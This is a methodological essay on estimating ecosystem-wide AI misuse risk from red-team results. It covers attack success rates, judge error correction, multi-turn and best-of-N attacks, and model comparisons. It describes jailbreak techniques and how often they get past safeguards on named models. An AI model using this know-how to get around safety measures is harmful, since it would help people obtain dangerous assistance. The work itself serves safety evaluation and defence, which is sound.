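# Estimating ecosystem-level misuse risk from per-model red-team results

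## What is being estimated, and what red-team results provide

Ecosystem-level misuse risk is the chance that a person who wants harmful help from AI gets it from at least one of the models within reach. The concern is usually serious misuse, such as help with a chemical or biological weapon or with breaking into computer systems. Developers build protections against such use into their models. Testers check those protections by attacking the models, usually one at a time, and report how often the attacks succeed. But a person refused by one model can usually try another, and needs only one of them to help.

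Suppose testers put the same 100 harmful requests to four models, once each, and every model refuses 90 of them. Each model's published compliance rate is 10 percent, whether or not the models comply with the same requests. If all four comply with the same ten, a person who tries all four gets help with ten requests, no more than from one model alone. If each complies with a different ten, the person gets help with 40. Distinguishing these cases requires an outcome matrix, a table that records the result of every attack on every request for every model. The matrix can be used to measure shared difficulty, the tendency of the same requests or attacks to be easy, or hard, against many models.

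People move between models. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyzes prompt logs that the security group Cisco Talos collected from attackers' machines. One attacker gave up on a censored model and switched to an uncensored version, which did the task without question. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably of Russian origin, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, concludes that the security of the whole ecosystem depends heavily on the weakest models an attacker can reach.

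### Safeguards, attacks and scores

Safeguards are the training, filters, monitors and account controls that keep a model from giving harmful help. Developers have committed to building, testing and sharing them, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). Developers can layer safeguards by training a model to refuse harmful requests and adding classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs.

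The layers can differ a lot in strength. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of one OpenAI model. An early variant with the classifiers switched off rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading biological screening, while variants with the full production safeguards refused throughout. After SecureBio reported the weakness, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. So a test result applies to a model in a particular configuration, which the model's name alone doesn't identify.

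A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. The provider can see requests, filter them and close accounts. An open-weight model is one whose parameters people can download and run themselves, so users can remove or bypass its safeguards. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones in tests at the UK AI Security Institute. Open-weight models set a minimum level of misuse risk for the ecosystem, because better safeguards on hosted models don't prevent people from using open-weight ones.

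A jailbreak is an input or technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Some work only on particular requests. A universal jailbreak is a single reusable one that works on most harmful requests in a domain. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking, defines "most" as more than 75 percent. Jailbreaks can also stop working, because developers can usually fix one once they learn of it (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*).

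Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Some red teams want only an example of failure. Others count successes, which requires a judge, the person or program that decides whether a response was a successful attack. They usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the measured share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeded, under stated rules for counting success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that the name is misleading, because the rate is the share of goals met, not of attacks that worked. If a tester fails nine times on a request and succeeds on the tenth, the request may still be recorded as a success.

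One-shot attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests that a model answers on a single attempt, and ASR@N is the share that it answers at least once in N attempts. Both are measured from a sample, and both depend on the per-attempt success probability, which is the chance that one attempt at one request succeeds against one model.

Published figures mostly describe individual models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the probability that a single attempt to get help with biological weapons gets past a model's safeguards. For models released in November 2026, it was 2.9 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.3 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol and 6.2 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines five evaluations, and a model scores higher for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing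 harmful ones. The index is useful to a company deciding which model to buy, but an adversary doesn't have to choose one model and can try several.

### The target is a function

The ecosystem success probability is the probability that an adversary with goal T, budget B and skill S gets adequate help from at least one model in the reachable set M:

P(T, B, S, M) = Pr(at least one model in M gives adequate help with T, given B and S)

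There is no single number to estimate, because the value changes with every argument. Part of the structure comes from Chouldechova and colleagues, who argue that an ASR has a clear meaning only relative to a threat model. Their threat model consists of a criterion for success, a distribution of goals, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's resources and information. In the function above, T covers the criterion and the goal, while B and S specify the conditions that matter most for misuse. The set M is an addition, since their definition concerns a single target system.

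**The goal, T.** Davies reports that finding a jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. A new release can also raise the risk for some goals while lowering it for others. Timm and colleagues found that an expert's attacks exposed ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, while the number in the other four domains was similar or higher on Grok 4.5. T must also specify what counts as an adequate answer, because a general overview of a subject and a complete working procedure are different goals, even if someone could request either in the same words.

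An adversary's **budget, B,** is the money, time or attempts available and, for hosted models, the number of accounts the adversary can lose and still continue. FAR.AI's announcement describes a race that ends when the attacker gives up, attracts enough attention to get caught, or finds a model that breaks. How much budget matters depends on the expected money, time or number of attempts needed to find a working jailbreak for a model, which FAR.AI found varied more than a hundredfold across four models. Davies reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. That increase would probably stop somebody with one free hour but may make no difference to somebody with a free week.

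**The skill, S.** Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 attacks that a program assembled at random and 500 that one experienced red-teamer specified, all from the same building blocks. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks (6.3 percent) and 385 of the expert's (77 percent) were universal in at least one domain. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the random attacks (1.8 percent) and 231 of the expert's (46 percent) were. Neither set produced a universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Skill may still help against those two, because the test left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

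An estimate of S has to cover what the adversary can copy from others as well as what the adversary knows. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3 percent of direct harmful requests, and with up to 99.4 percent when the attacker used one short, reusable piece of text. Finding such a text may take expertise, but an adversary who copies one needs very little.

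This is why "a determined adversary" has no clear meaning until B and S are specified. A novice with a free account and a spare evening may be as determined as a state laboratory with a staff of specialists, but against the same models the probability could be close to zero for the novice and close to one for the laboratory. Davies reports that the UK institute found jailbreaks for every frontier model it tested, which is good evidence about adversaries with that institute's skill and time but much weaker evidence about the novice.

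**The reachable set, M,** can differ between people, depending on what they can pay for, which services accept them and what hardware they own. M also needs a date. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) explains that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. Most scores in its first month of regular testing were flat, but one Anthropic model's score for answering benign biology prompts jumped from about 37 to 57 percent in early November 2026. This shows that a model's refusal behaviour can shift after release, but it is not evidence of more misuse, because the prompts were harmless.

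The function defined here assumes that "at least one model" gives all of the help, so it is too low for an adversary who can divide a task among several models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) showed experimentally that an adversary of fixed strength can misuse models together even when each is safe alone, by combining models with different capabilities and different degrees of refusal training.

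### Why the average is the wrong summary

The average of the models' success rates estimates the chance of success for a person who picks one model at random, makes one attempt of the kind in the benchmark, and then stops. For the three biology figures from Gray Swan's tracker, the average is 4.1 percent. Someone with a serious harmful purpose is unlikely to behave this way.

A person who makes the same attempt once on each of the three models has at least a 6.2 percent chance of breaking at least one, because attempts on Gemini 4 Neon alone succeed at that rate. The chance is at most 12.4 percent, the sum of the three models' rates, and equals that sum only if no attempt works on more than one model. Further attempts can only raise the chance.

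The average can fall even when the risk does not. If a fourth model that never breaks is added, the average drops to 3.1 percent, but the adversary is as likely to succeed as before because the three older models are still available. The new model's marginal contribution, the change in the ecosystem success probability when one model is added or removed, is zero. A series of well-defended releases could steadily lower the average without making misuse any harder.

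Averaging over attempts also hides differences between people. One tally on Gray Swan's tracker, covering 26 models, lists 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8 percent. Of the 4,508 red-teamers in the same tally, 1,179 (26 percent) got at least one break. The rest got none, whether for lack of skill or persistence. Neither percentage is the ecosystem success probability for a particular adversary, but the second is more relevant to misuse risk because it measures success per person.

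### A jailbreak, useful help, and harm

A successful jailbreak, useful help for the attacker, and resulting harm are separate events, though they are easy to conflate. Red-team results mostly concern the jailbreak.

In the tests by Timm and colleagues, an automated judge counted a response as a success if it substantially complied with the request, addressed the attacker's goal and contained at least half of the harmful content on a checklist drawn from another AI model's answers. Specialists in red teaming, but not in chemistry or biology, then labelled 600 responses to check the judge. They assessed whether an answer was specific and consistent enough for an expert to assess its accuracy, but nobody had to establish that it was accurate, so a detailed answer with a fatal mistake could pass. This method is sensible for measuring safeguards, but it probably overestimates how often the models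 gave useful help.

A count of jailbreaks can also miss help that people get from models. An uncensored model has no safeguards to break, so its help would not be counted. In another case from the Talos logs, a model pushed back against a person running denial-of-service attacks, which knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic, but only after the person had the finished tools. A single developer's records also cannot show whether a person it refused got help from another developer's model. For example, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity, but Anthropic's records alone cannot rule out that the person got that help elsewhere.

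The evidence on how often AI help leads to harm is mixed. Biasini found that an attacker's existing skill largely determined what AI could do for them. Novices got malicious programs that worked but had few functions, and they could not improve them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) puts more emphasis on how the gap between novices and skilled attackers is narrowing. In its cases, a hacktivist, several criminals and a state espionage operator each sustained campaigns against multiple victims that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. One extortion affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. Neither set of cases is representative, because Talos saw attackers careless enough to leave logs behind and Anthropic chose its most notable cases. Still, both fit the view that skill helps attackers both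 to get past safeguards and to use the model's output.

Anthropic measures AI's effect on harm as uplift, meaning how much more harm an actor caused with AI than they would have caused without it. The ecosystem success probability is only the chance that an adversary who tries will get adequate help. Converting it to expected harm would also require the number of people who try and the extra harm that results when they get help, and red teams measure neither.

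There is also no agreed way yet to compare safeguards across models, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI. The first step is therefore to make the rates comparable. The next steps are to extend them from one attempt to many, combine them across models, and correct for shared weaknesses and sampling error. The last steps are to account for cost and differences in capability, and then to publish.

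## Putting attack success rates on the same footing

An attack success rate of 30 percent can mean quite different things in two reports. One team may have counted only the requests that a model answered on the first try, while the other counted any request that it answered at least once in 400 tries. The teams may also have defined success differently, with one accepting every reply that wasn't a refusal and the other only specific and convincing answers. Any formula for combining models needs one probability per model, and the result is meaningful only if all the probabilities are for the same kind of event.

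Chouldechova and colleagues treat a measured ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on what they call the threat model (the success criterion, goals and conditions) and on the rule for turning many attempts into one result per goal. Two ASRs are comparable if they have conceptual coherence, meaning that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing, and measurement validity, meaning that each ASR measures its probability well. Comparing three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one lacks conceptual coherence, and enrolling more patients doesn't fix that. A comparison can lack measurement validity even when testers run the same test on both models, for instance if one developer trained its model on the test's requests.

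### Counting rules

Chouldechova and colleagues list several quantities that papers report as ASR. These four matter most for misuse estimates:

| Counting rule | What the percentage means |
|---|---|
| One-shot | Share of requests on which a single attempt succeeded |
| At least once in N samples (ASR@N) | Share of requests on which one or more of N responses succeeded |
| At least one attack in a set | Share of requests on which one or more of several different attacks succeeded |
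| Best single attack | Share of requests on which the most successful attack in the set worked, using that attack throughout |

Metrics with the same name can measure different things. For example, some papers use "Top-1" for the rate at which at least one attack in a set succeeds, while others use it for the success rate of the best single attack, which can never be higher and may be far lower.

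A 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat and reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31. The attack that scored 0.89 ran each request under 49 sampling settings, drew eight responses from each, and kept the most promising of the 392. The attack that scored 0.31 optimized a string of characters to append to the request, then drew one response. A request with a 1 percent chance of success per sample has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 samples, so the gap is weak evidence of which attack is better. A fairer comparison would have tried 392 of the strings that the second attack generated during optimization.

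Chouldechova and colleagues then reran part of the experiment. The one-shot ASR stayed at about 0.2 under nearly all the sampling settings, but the share of requests answered at least once in 49 samples rose with temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Raising the temperature lowered the chance of success on many requests, but also moved more requests from practically no chance to a small one. Two models with the same one-shot ASR can therefore have different rates over many attempts, so the one-shot average alone is not enough to calculate the many-attempt rate.

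They also sampled 50 responses to each of 160 plain requests, with no attack, from Llama 2 7B Chat at a high temperature, and got a success rate of 0.83. In an earlier study, which used a slightly different judge, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 0.88 on that model and most of the others scored below 0.6. The comparison shows that a counting rule can raise the measured success rate as much as a sophisticated attack can. It doesn't show how robust current models are, because Llama 2 dates from 2023.

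The number of attempts allowed can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared an attack that repeatedly rewrites a request with one that wraps it in a science-fiction story. Against Vicuna 7B, another old open-weight model, the rewriting attack had a success rate of 64 percent and the story attack 32 percent when rewriting could draw up to 25 responses and the story attack only one. When each could draw up to five, the rates were 16 percent for rewriting and 66 percent for the story. The second comparison also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

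### The choice of requests

A test may also contain requests that aren't harmful. In the study of 17 jailbreak methods, models complied with between 31 and 52 percent of the test requests without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the test's ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy at the time, and found that complying would clearly break the policy in one case, might break it in seven, and clearly would not break it in two. An ASR from such a test counts acceptable answers along with safeguard failures.

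Even when all the requests are harmful, the mix of subjects affects the overall ASR. Suppose a model complies with 2 percent of biology requests and 20 percent of fraud requests. Its ASR is 3.8 percent on a test that is 90 percent biology and 10 percent fraud, and 18.2 percent if those shares are reversed. If the report gives a rate for each subject, anyone can recalculate the overall ASR for a different mix. For a misuse estimate, it is usually better to use only the rate for the adversary's goal, T.

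Rates for different subjects are hard to compare because nobody has matched the difficulty of the requests. The 20 percent rate for fraud might be due to weaker safeguards in that area or to milder requests.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages that are rare in training data. Its success rate across three models was 96.0 percent when a judge counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7 percent when a language model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers read Vicuna's 50 replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

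Much of that gap comes from a difference in the success criterion. "Did not refuse" and "gave useful help" are different events, and no formula can convert the probability of one into the probability of the other. A judge will also make mistakes in applying any fixed criterion, but the measured success rate can be corrected for those mistakes if their frequency is known.

Let *a* be the true share of responses that meet the criterion. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it counts as successes. Real successes make up a share *a* of all responses, so correct verdicts of success contribute TPR × a to the measured rate. Real failures make up the other 1 − a, so mistaken verdicts of success contribute FPR × (1 − a). Adding the two gives the formula in Chouldechova and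 colleagues:

expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

The right-hand side equals FPR + (TPR − FPR) × a. Subtracting FPR and dividing by (TPR − FPR) gives the true rate:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists have long used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both apply it to AI judges. The two error rates come from a calibration set, a sample of responses with trusted labels, usually from people.

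#### Two equally safe models with different scores

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each have a true rate of 0.5, and the judge is right about 80 percent of the responses from each. Model A nevertheless gets an expected ASR of 0.46 and model B gets 0.60. Those figures imply that the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on model A's responses, and a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on model B's:

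- Model A: 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46
- Model B: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

With the right error rates for each model, the correction gives the true attack success rate: (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5 for model A, and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5 for model B.

Suppose the testers instead average the judge's error rates over both models, getting a TPR of 0.83 and an FPR of 0.23. The corrected rates are then 0.38 for model A and 0.62 for model B, so the correction widens the gap between two equally safe models from 0.14 to 0.23. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that this problem gets worse as TPR − FPR shrinks, because the formula divides by that difference. If the judge is weak, or its error rates were measured on a different model, it may be better to leave the ASR uncorrected and say so.

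Judges seem to make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which the choice of judge changed which model looked safer. A rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24 percent on Claude Haiku and 40 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge built on ChatGPT put it at 64 and 36 percent.

#### When successes are rare

False positives matter most for well-defended models, because almost every attack on them fails and the judge could mistake any of those failures for a success. The table shows the attack success rates that a fairly good judge, with a TPR of 90 percent and an FPR of 1 percent, would report at four true rates.

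| True rate | Expected ASR | Share of counted successes that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9% | 9% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 52% |
| 0.1% | 1.09% | 92% |
| 0.01% | 1.01% | 99% |

The models in the last two rows differ tenfold in safety, but their measured attack success rates are nearly the same because both rates mostly reflect the judge's errors.

The correction helps only if testers know the FPR precisely. A measured ASR of 3 percent corresponds to a true rate of about 2.2 percent if the FPR is 1 percent, and to zero if the FPR is 3 percent. If the FPR is higher still, the formula gives a negative number, which means the test can't distinguish the model from one that never breaks. Telling an FPR of 1 percent from one of 3 percent takes many labels, since 500 attacks that really failed would produce only about five false positives at the lower rate. It is often easier for people to read every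 response the judge counted as a success, since there are few of them at these rates, but this won't find successes that the judge missed.

Repeated attempts make the problem worse, because each response gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1 percent FPR that sees 50 failed responses to each request would wrongly count 39.5 percent of requests as successes, if its mistakes were independent. The correction above applies to single responses, so testers who report ASR@N need to check the judge's accuracy across all N attempts.

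#### How good the judges are

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares automated judges with human majority votes on 596 responses. A classifier trained for the task caught 97.4 percent of the real successes, and 83.5 percent of the responses it flagged were real successes. On that sample, it would report an ASR about 1.17 times the true rate. Three general language models used as judges rarely flagged a harmless response, but they caught only between 6 and 65 percent of the real successes, so the weakest would report less than a tenth of the true rate.

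*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected more than 6,000 human labels on responses from four open-weight models under five attacks, and found that four widely used judges did little better than chance. It also multiplied each attack's success rate (ASR) by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people agreed were harmful. In one comparison, this adjustment moved the attack with the highest ASR to last place. That attack generates a very large number of responses and picks out those a judge scores as harmful, so it tends to select responses the judge has wrongly flagged.

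"Little better than chance" probably overstates the problem for ordinary testing, because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged. This left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Correcting for precision removes false positives but does not add back the successes that the judge missed. Testers also cannot apply one model's precision figure to another, because precision falls as real successes get rarer, even when the judge's true and false positive rates stay the same.

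A judge can also give different verdicts on the same response. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) asked judges for repeated verdicts and counted a success only if all of them were "harmful". With the judge's temperature at zero, requiring ten verdicts gave the same ASR as requiring one. With the temperature at 1.0, the ASR of one attack fell from 86 to 32 percent under the ten-verdict rule. The exact sizes are uncertain because some of their tests used only ten requests. Few papers report the judge's temperature. Judging a saved response several times is a sensible check, but requiring the jailbreak itself to work ten times would be too strict for a misuse estimate, since the adversary may need only one answer.

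### One configuration or many

Most attacks have settings, such as the style of persuasion or the number of rounds, and papers often report results only for the settings that worked best. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) proposes reporting results for every configuration tested, along with two summary measures.

The variant sensitivity measure (VSM) is how far the average configuration falls below the best one, as a share of the best:

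VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

It is zero if all configurations do equally well, and close to one if a single configuration does well and the rest fail. Union coverage is the share of requests on which at least one configuration succeeded.

Two attacks, PAIR and bijection learning, were tested on small open-weight models with 100 harmful requests. PAIR, which uses a second language model to refine a request over several rounds, was run with three styles of persuasion and up to three rounds. Bijection learning, which teaches the target model a code and then sends the request in that code, was run in 36 configurations.

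| Attack and model | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral 7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

An adversary who picks settings blindly will usually do much worse than the best configuration's ASR, and the VSM measures this shortfall. Trying many settings will yield more successes than the best configuration alone, because different configurations succeed on different requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, 17 of the 100 requests succeeded under the best configuration, but 43 succeeded under at least one configuration.

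Union coverage is closer to what a persistent adversary could achieve, so it is the more useful of the two for misuse estimates. But the bijection union gave each request 36 attempts, while the best configuration gave it one, so some of the gap may come from repetition alone. Running the best configuration 36 times would show how much. Judge errors also accumulate across attempts. If the judge had a false positive rate of 1 percent and its errors were independent, 36 attempts would produce a union coverage of about 30 percent for a model that never gave harmful help.

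The VSM depends heavily on which configurations the testers include. On Qwen3 0.6B, 24 of the 36 bijection configurations never succeeded. Without them the VSM would be 0.59 instead of 0.86, although the attack and its union coverage would be unchanged. A VSM is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the configurations tested.

Maple and colleagues accept that the best ASR is meaningful, since it shows what the strongest tested configuration can do, but they object to reporting it alone. Even reporting every configuration's ASR isn't enough to calculate union coverage, because that requires knowing which requests each configuration succeeded on. An outcome matrix contains this information.

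### One prompt or a conversation

In a single-turn test, the attacker sends one prompt and the judge scores one response. A multi-turn test lets the attacker adapt to the model's replies, for example by rephrasing after a refusal or building up to the harmful request gradually. People who misuse models can do this too, so a single-turn attack success rate may understate what they achieve.

The largest comparisons come from Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in showing that models need extra protection. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, tested eight open-weight models and found an average ASR of 13 percent in single-turn tests and 64 percent in multi-turn tests. The rate rose for all eight models. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, then tested 15 closed models, several of which newer versions have since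 replaced, and found gaps in both directions:

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

The rate increased about fourfold for Gemini 3 Pro and ninefold for GPT-5.4 but fell by three-quarters for Nova 2 Lite, so no single factor could convert one kind of rate into the other. The two Grok rows show that one setting can halve a model's multi-turn ASR.

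The gaps between the single-turn and multi-turn rates are harder to interpret. The single-turn rate is a share of prompts, while the multi-turn rate is a share of attacks, with nearly five attacks in an average conversation. Cisco chose many of the prompts because they had worked well before, tested the models without the filters that a finished product might have, and did not recheck the verdicts for the 2026 report. Nova 2 Lite's rate fell from 34 percent in single-turn tests to 8 percent in multi-turn tests, which is odd because a multi-turn attacker can adapt. The fall may be due more to differences between the two sets of tests than to the model. The figures are good evidence that the two kinds of test can rank models differently, but weaker evidence of how much a conversation helps an attacker.

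"Multi-turn" also covers many different procedures. *MT-JailBench* (2026) notes that a higher multi-turn ASR may come from better prompts, a better policy on when to retry or change direction, or simply more attempts. One technique can also account for most of the difference. *APort Vault* (2026) reports how often AI agents made unauthorized payments under six kinds of attack. The multi-turn rate was about 14 times the single-turn rate overall, but nearly all of the increase came from attacks using forged receipts, which succeeded in 1 of 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 of 2,183 multi-turn attempts. Without that category, the multi-turn rate was only twice the single-turn rate.

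### What to convert, re-run or leave out

Some differences between reports can be corrected with arithmetic alone, while others require regrading old responses or running new attacks. Which method is needed depends mostly on what records the testers kept. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because the logs from earlier studies weren't detailed enough to reanalyze.

| How the reports differ | What to do | What it requires |
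|---|---|---|
| Mix of subjects | Convert: use the rate for the relevant goal, or reweight | Rates for each subject |
| Judge errors, with the same success criterion | Convert: apply the correction | TPR and FPR for each model and attack |
| Success criterion or judge | Re-score every response with one judge | Saved responses |
| Number of attempts | Convert: recount at a common number; otherwise re-run | Results of individual attempts |
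| Attack configurations | Convert: take the union over a common set; otherwise re-run | Results for each request and configuration |
| Single-turn and multi-turn tests | Re-run with the same goals and limits | Access to the models |
| Safeguards switched on or off | Re-run on the version that the adversary can reach | Access to that version |

When the models' responses have been saved, re-scoring them should come first because it takes much less work than attacking the models again. But re-scoring can't supply responses the testers never collected, such as those an adaptive attacker would have drawn out.

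An analyst should refuse to combine two rates in any of these cases:

- One report counts non-refusals, the other counts useful help, and the responses are gone.
- A report doesn't say how many attempts it allowed per request, or how it decided what counted as a success.
- The requests cover different goals, and neither report breaks its results down by subject.
- The judge's FPR could plausibly be as large as the measured ASR. The data are then consistent with a true rate of zero, and the analyst can give only an upper limit.

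A rate that fails these tests can still be useful on its own. One response that a specialist has confirmed as harmful proves the model can be broken, even if the testers miscounted the rest. A sound one-shot ASR is a minimum for the same attack's success rate on the same requests with more attempts.

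## From one attempt to many attempts against one model

An adversary who keeps trying can do far better than a model's single-attempt success rate suggests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests with Shade, an automated search that tries many routes to a harmful answer. Outside biology and chemistry, single attempts on the Beam model rarely worked, but in most scenarios the search could still find one that did. Testers usually can't make as many attempts as a determined adversary would, so they have to predict the result of many attempts from a few.

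### Repeated attempts at one request

Let p be the per-attempt success probability for one request against one model. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so:

P(at least one success in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 1 percent, Nguyen and colleagues calculate that the chance of at least one success is about 60 percent after 90 attempts. It rises to about 95 percent after 300. When p is small, an adversary needs roughly 0.7/p attempts for an even chance of success and 3/p for a 95 percent chance.

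The formula holds if every attempt targets the same request, p stays constant, and a failure doesn't change the chances of the next attempt. These conditions fit best-of-N jailbreaking well, since a program submits random variants of a prompt without looking at the replies, but they fit poorly when a person reads each refusal and thinks about what to try next.

### Why the average probability gives the wrong answer

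Published success rates are usually averages over many requests, and using such an average as p can overstate the success rate after repeated attempts. Suppose an attempt succeeds 18 percent of the time on half of the requests and never on the other half. The model's one-shot ASR is then 9 percent. With p at 9 percent, the formula gives a success rate of over 99.9 percent after 100 attempts, but the true figure is 50 percent because half of the requests never succeed.

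When requests vary in difficulty, using their average p always overestimates the chance of success over many attempts. The first few percentage points of p add more to that chance than later ones do, so a mixture of easy and hard requests yields fewer successes than the same number of average ones. The correct method is to apply the formula to each request and then average the results. Using the average p is right only for an adversary who picks a new request at random for every attempt and would be satisfied with an answer to any of them, which is true of few people with a serious harmful purpose.

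Real requests differ this much. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. They sampled 10,000 responses to each request and compared the results with a single response from each model's most predictable setting.

| Model | Requests answered harmfully in one response | At least once in 10,000 responses |
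|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo 3 never gave a harmful answer to 82 percent of the requests, even after 10,000 attempts at each. If every request had a 0.3 percent chance of success per attempt, practically all of them would have succeeded within that many attempts. With a 0.03 percent chance, 95 percent would have. The higher figures in the table may partly reflect the judge's mistakes, which add up over 10,000 responses.

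"Never" also applies only to the wording tested. Angell and colleagues had another model reword most of the requests 25 times each, without trying to get around safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million for the original wording and 19 percent for the most successful rewording. So even against the same model, p depends on the adversary's goal and on how they generate attempts, including whether they repeat one wording or vary it.

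### Why success rates climb slowly

After N attempts at each request, most requests with a per-attempt success probability p well above 1/N have succeeded, and most with p well below 1/N have not. The share of requests that have not succeeded is therefore roughly the share with p below 1/N, which depends almost entirely on how many very hard requests the test contains.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains a puzzle in an earlier study of best-of-N jailbreaking. On each request, the chance that all N attempts fail should shrink exponentially with N, and an analysis of 159 harmful requests confirmed this. But the average success rate approached 100 percent much more slowly, following a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the remaining gap by the same factor. Both patterns can hold if enough requests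 have a near-zero chance of success per attempt, because the attack then keeps succeeding on new requests long after it has succeeded on the easy ones. Llama 3 8B was an exception, and its success rate climbed faster than any power law. The attack succeeded on every request within the attempt budget, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the climb.

### The SABER method

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this idea into a prediction method called SABER. It has four steps:

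1. Make n attempts at each request and count the successes, k, for each one.
2. Assume that the values of p across requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/(α + β). If α is below 1, many requests lie close to zero.
3. Find the α and β that make the observed counts most likely. The probability of k successes in n attempts is C(n, k) × B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β), which is the beta-binomial distribution.
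4. Average (1 − p)^N over the fitted curve to get the share of requests on which all N attempts fail, and subtract it from one.

In step 3, C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. B(x, y) is Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers.

Fitting a beta-binomial to the counts works better than treating k/n as each request's true probability, because the fit allows for the chance that a request with no observed successes will succeed later. A request with no successes in 100 attempts has an observed rate of zero, but its p could easily be one in 1,000, which would give it a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

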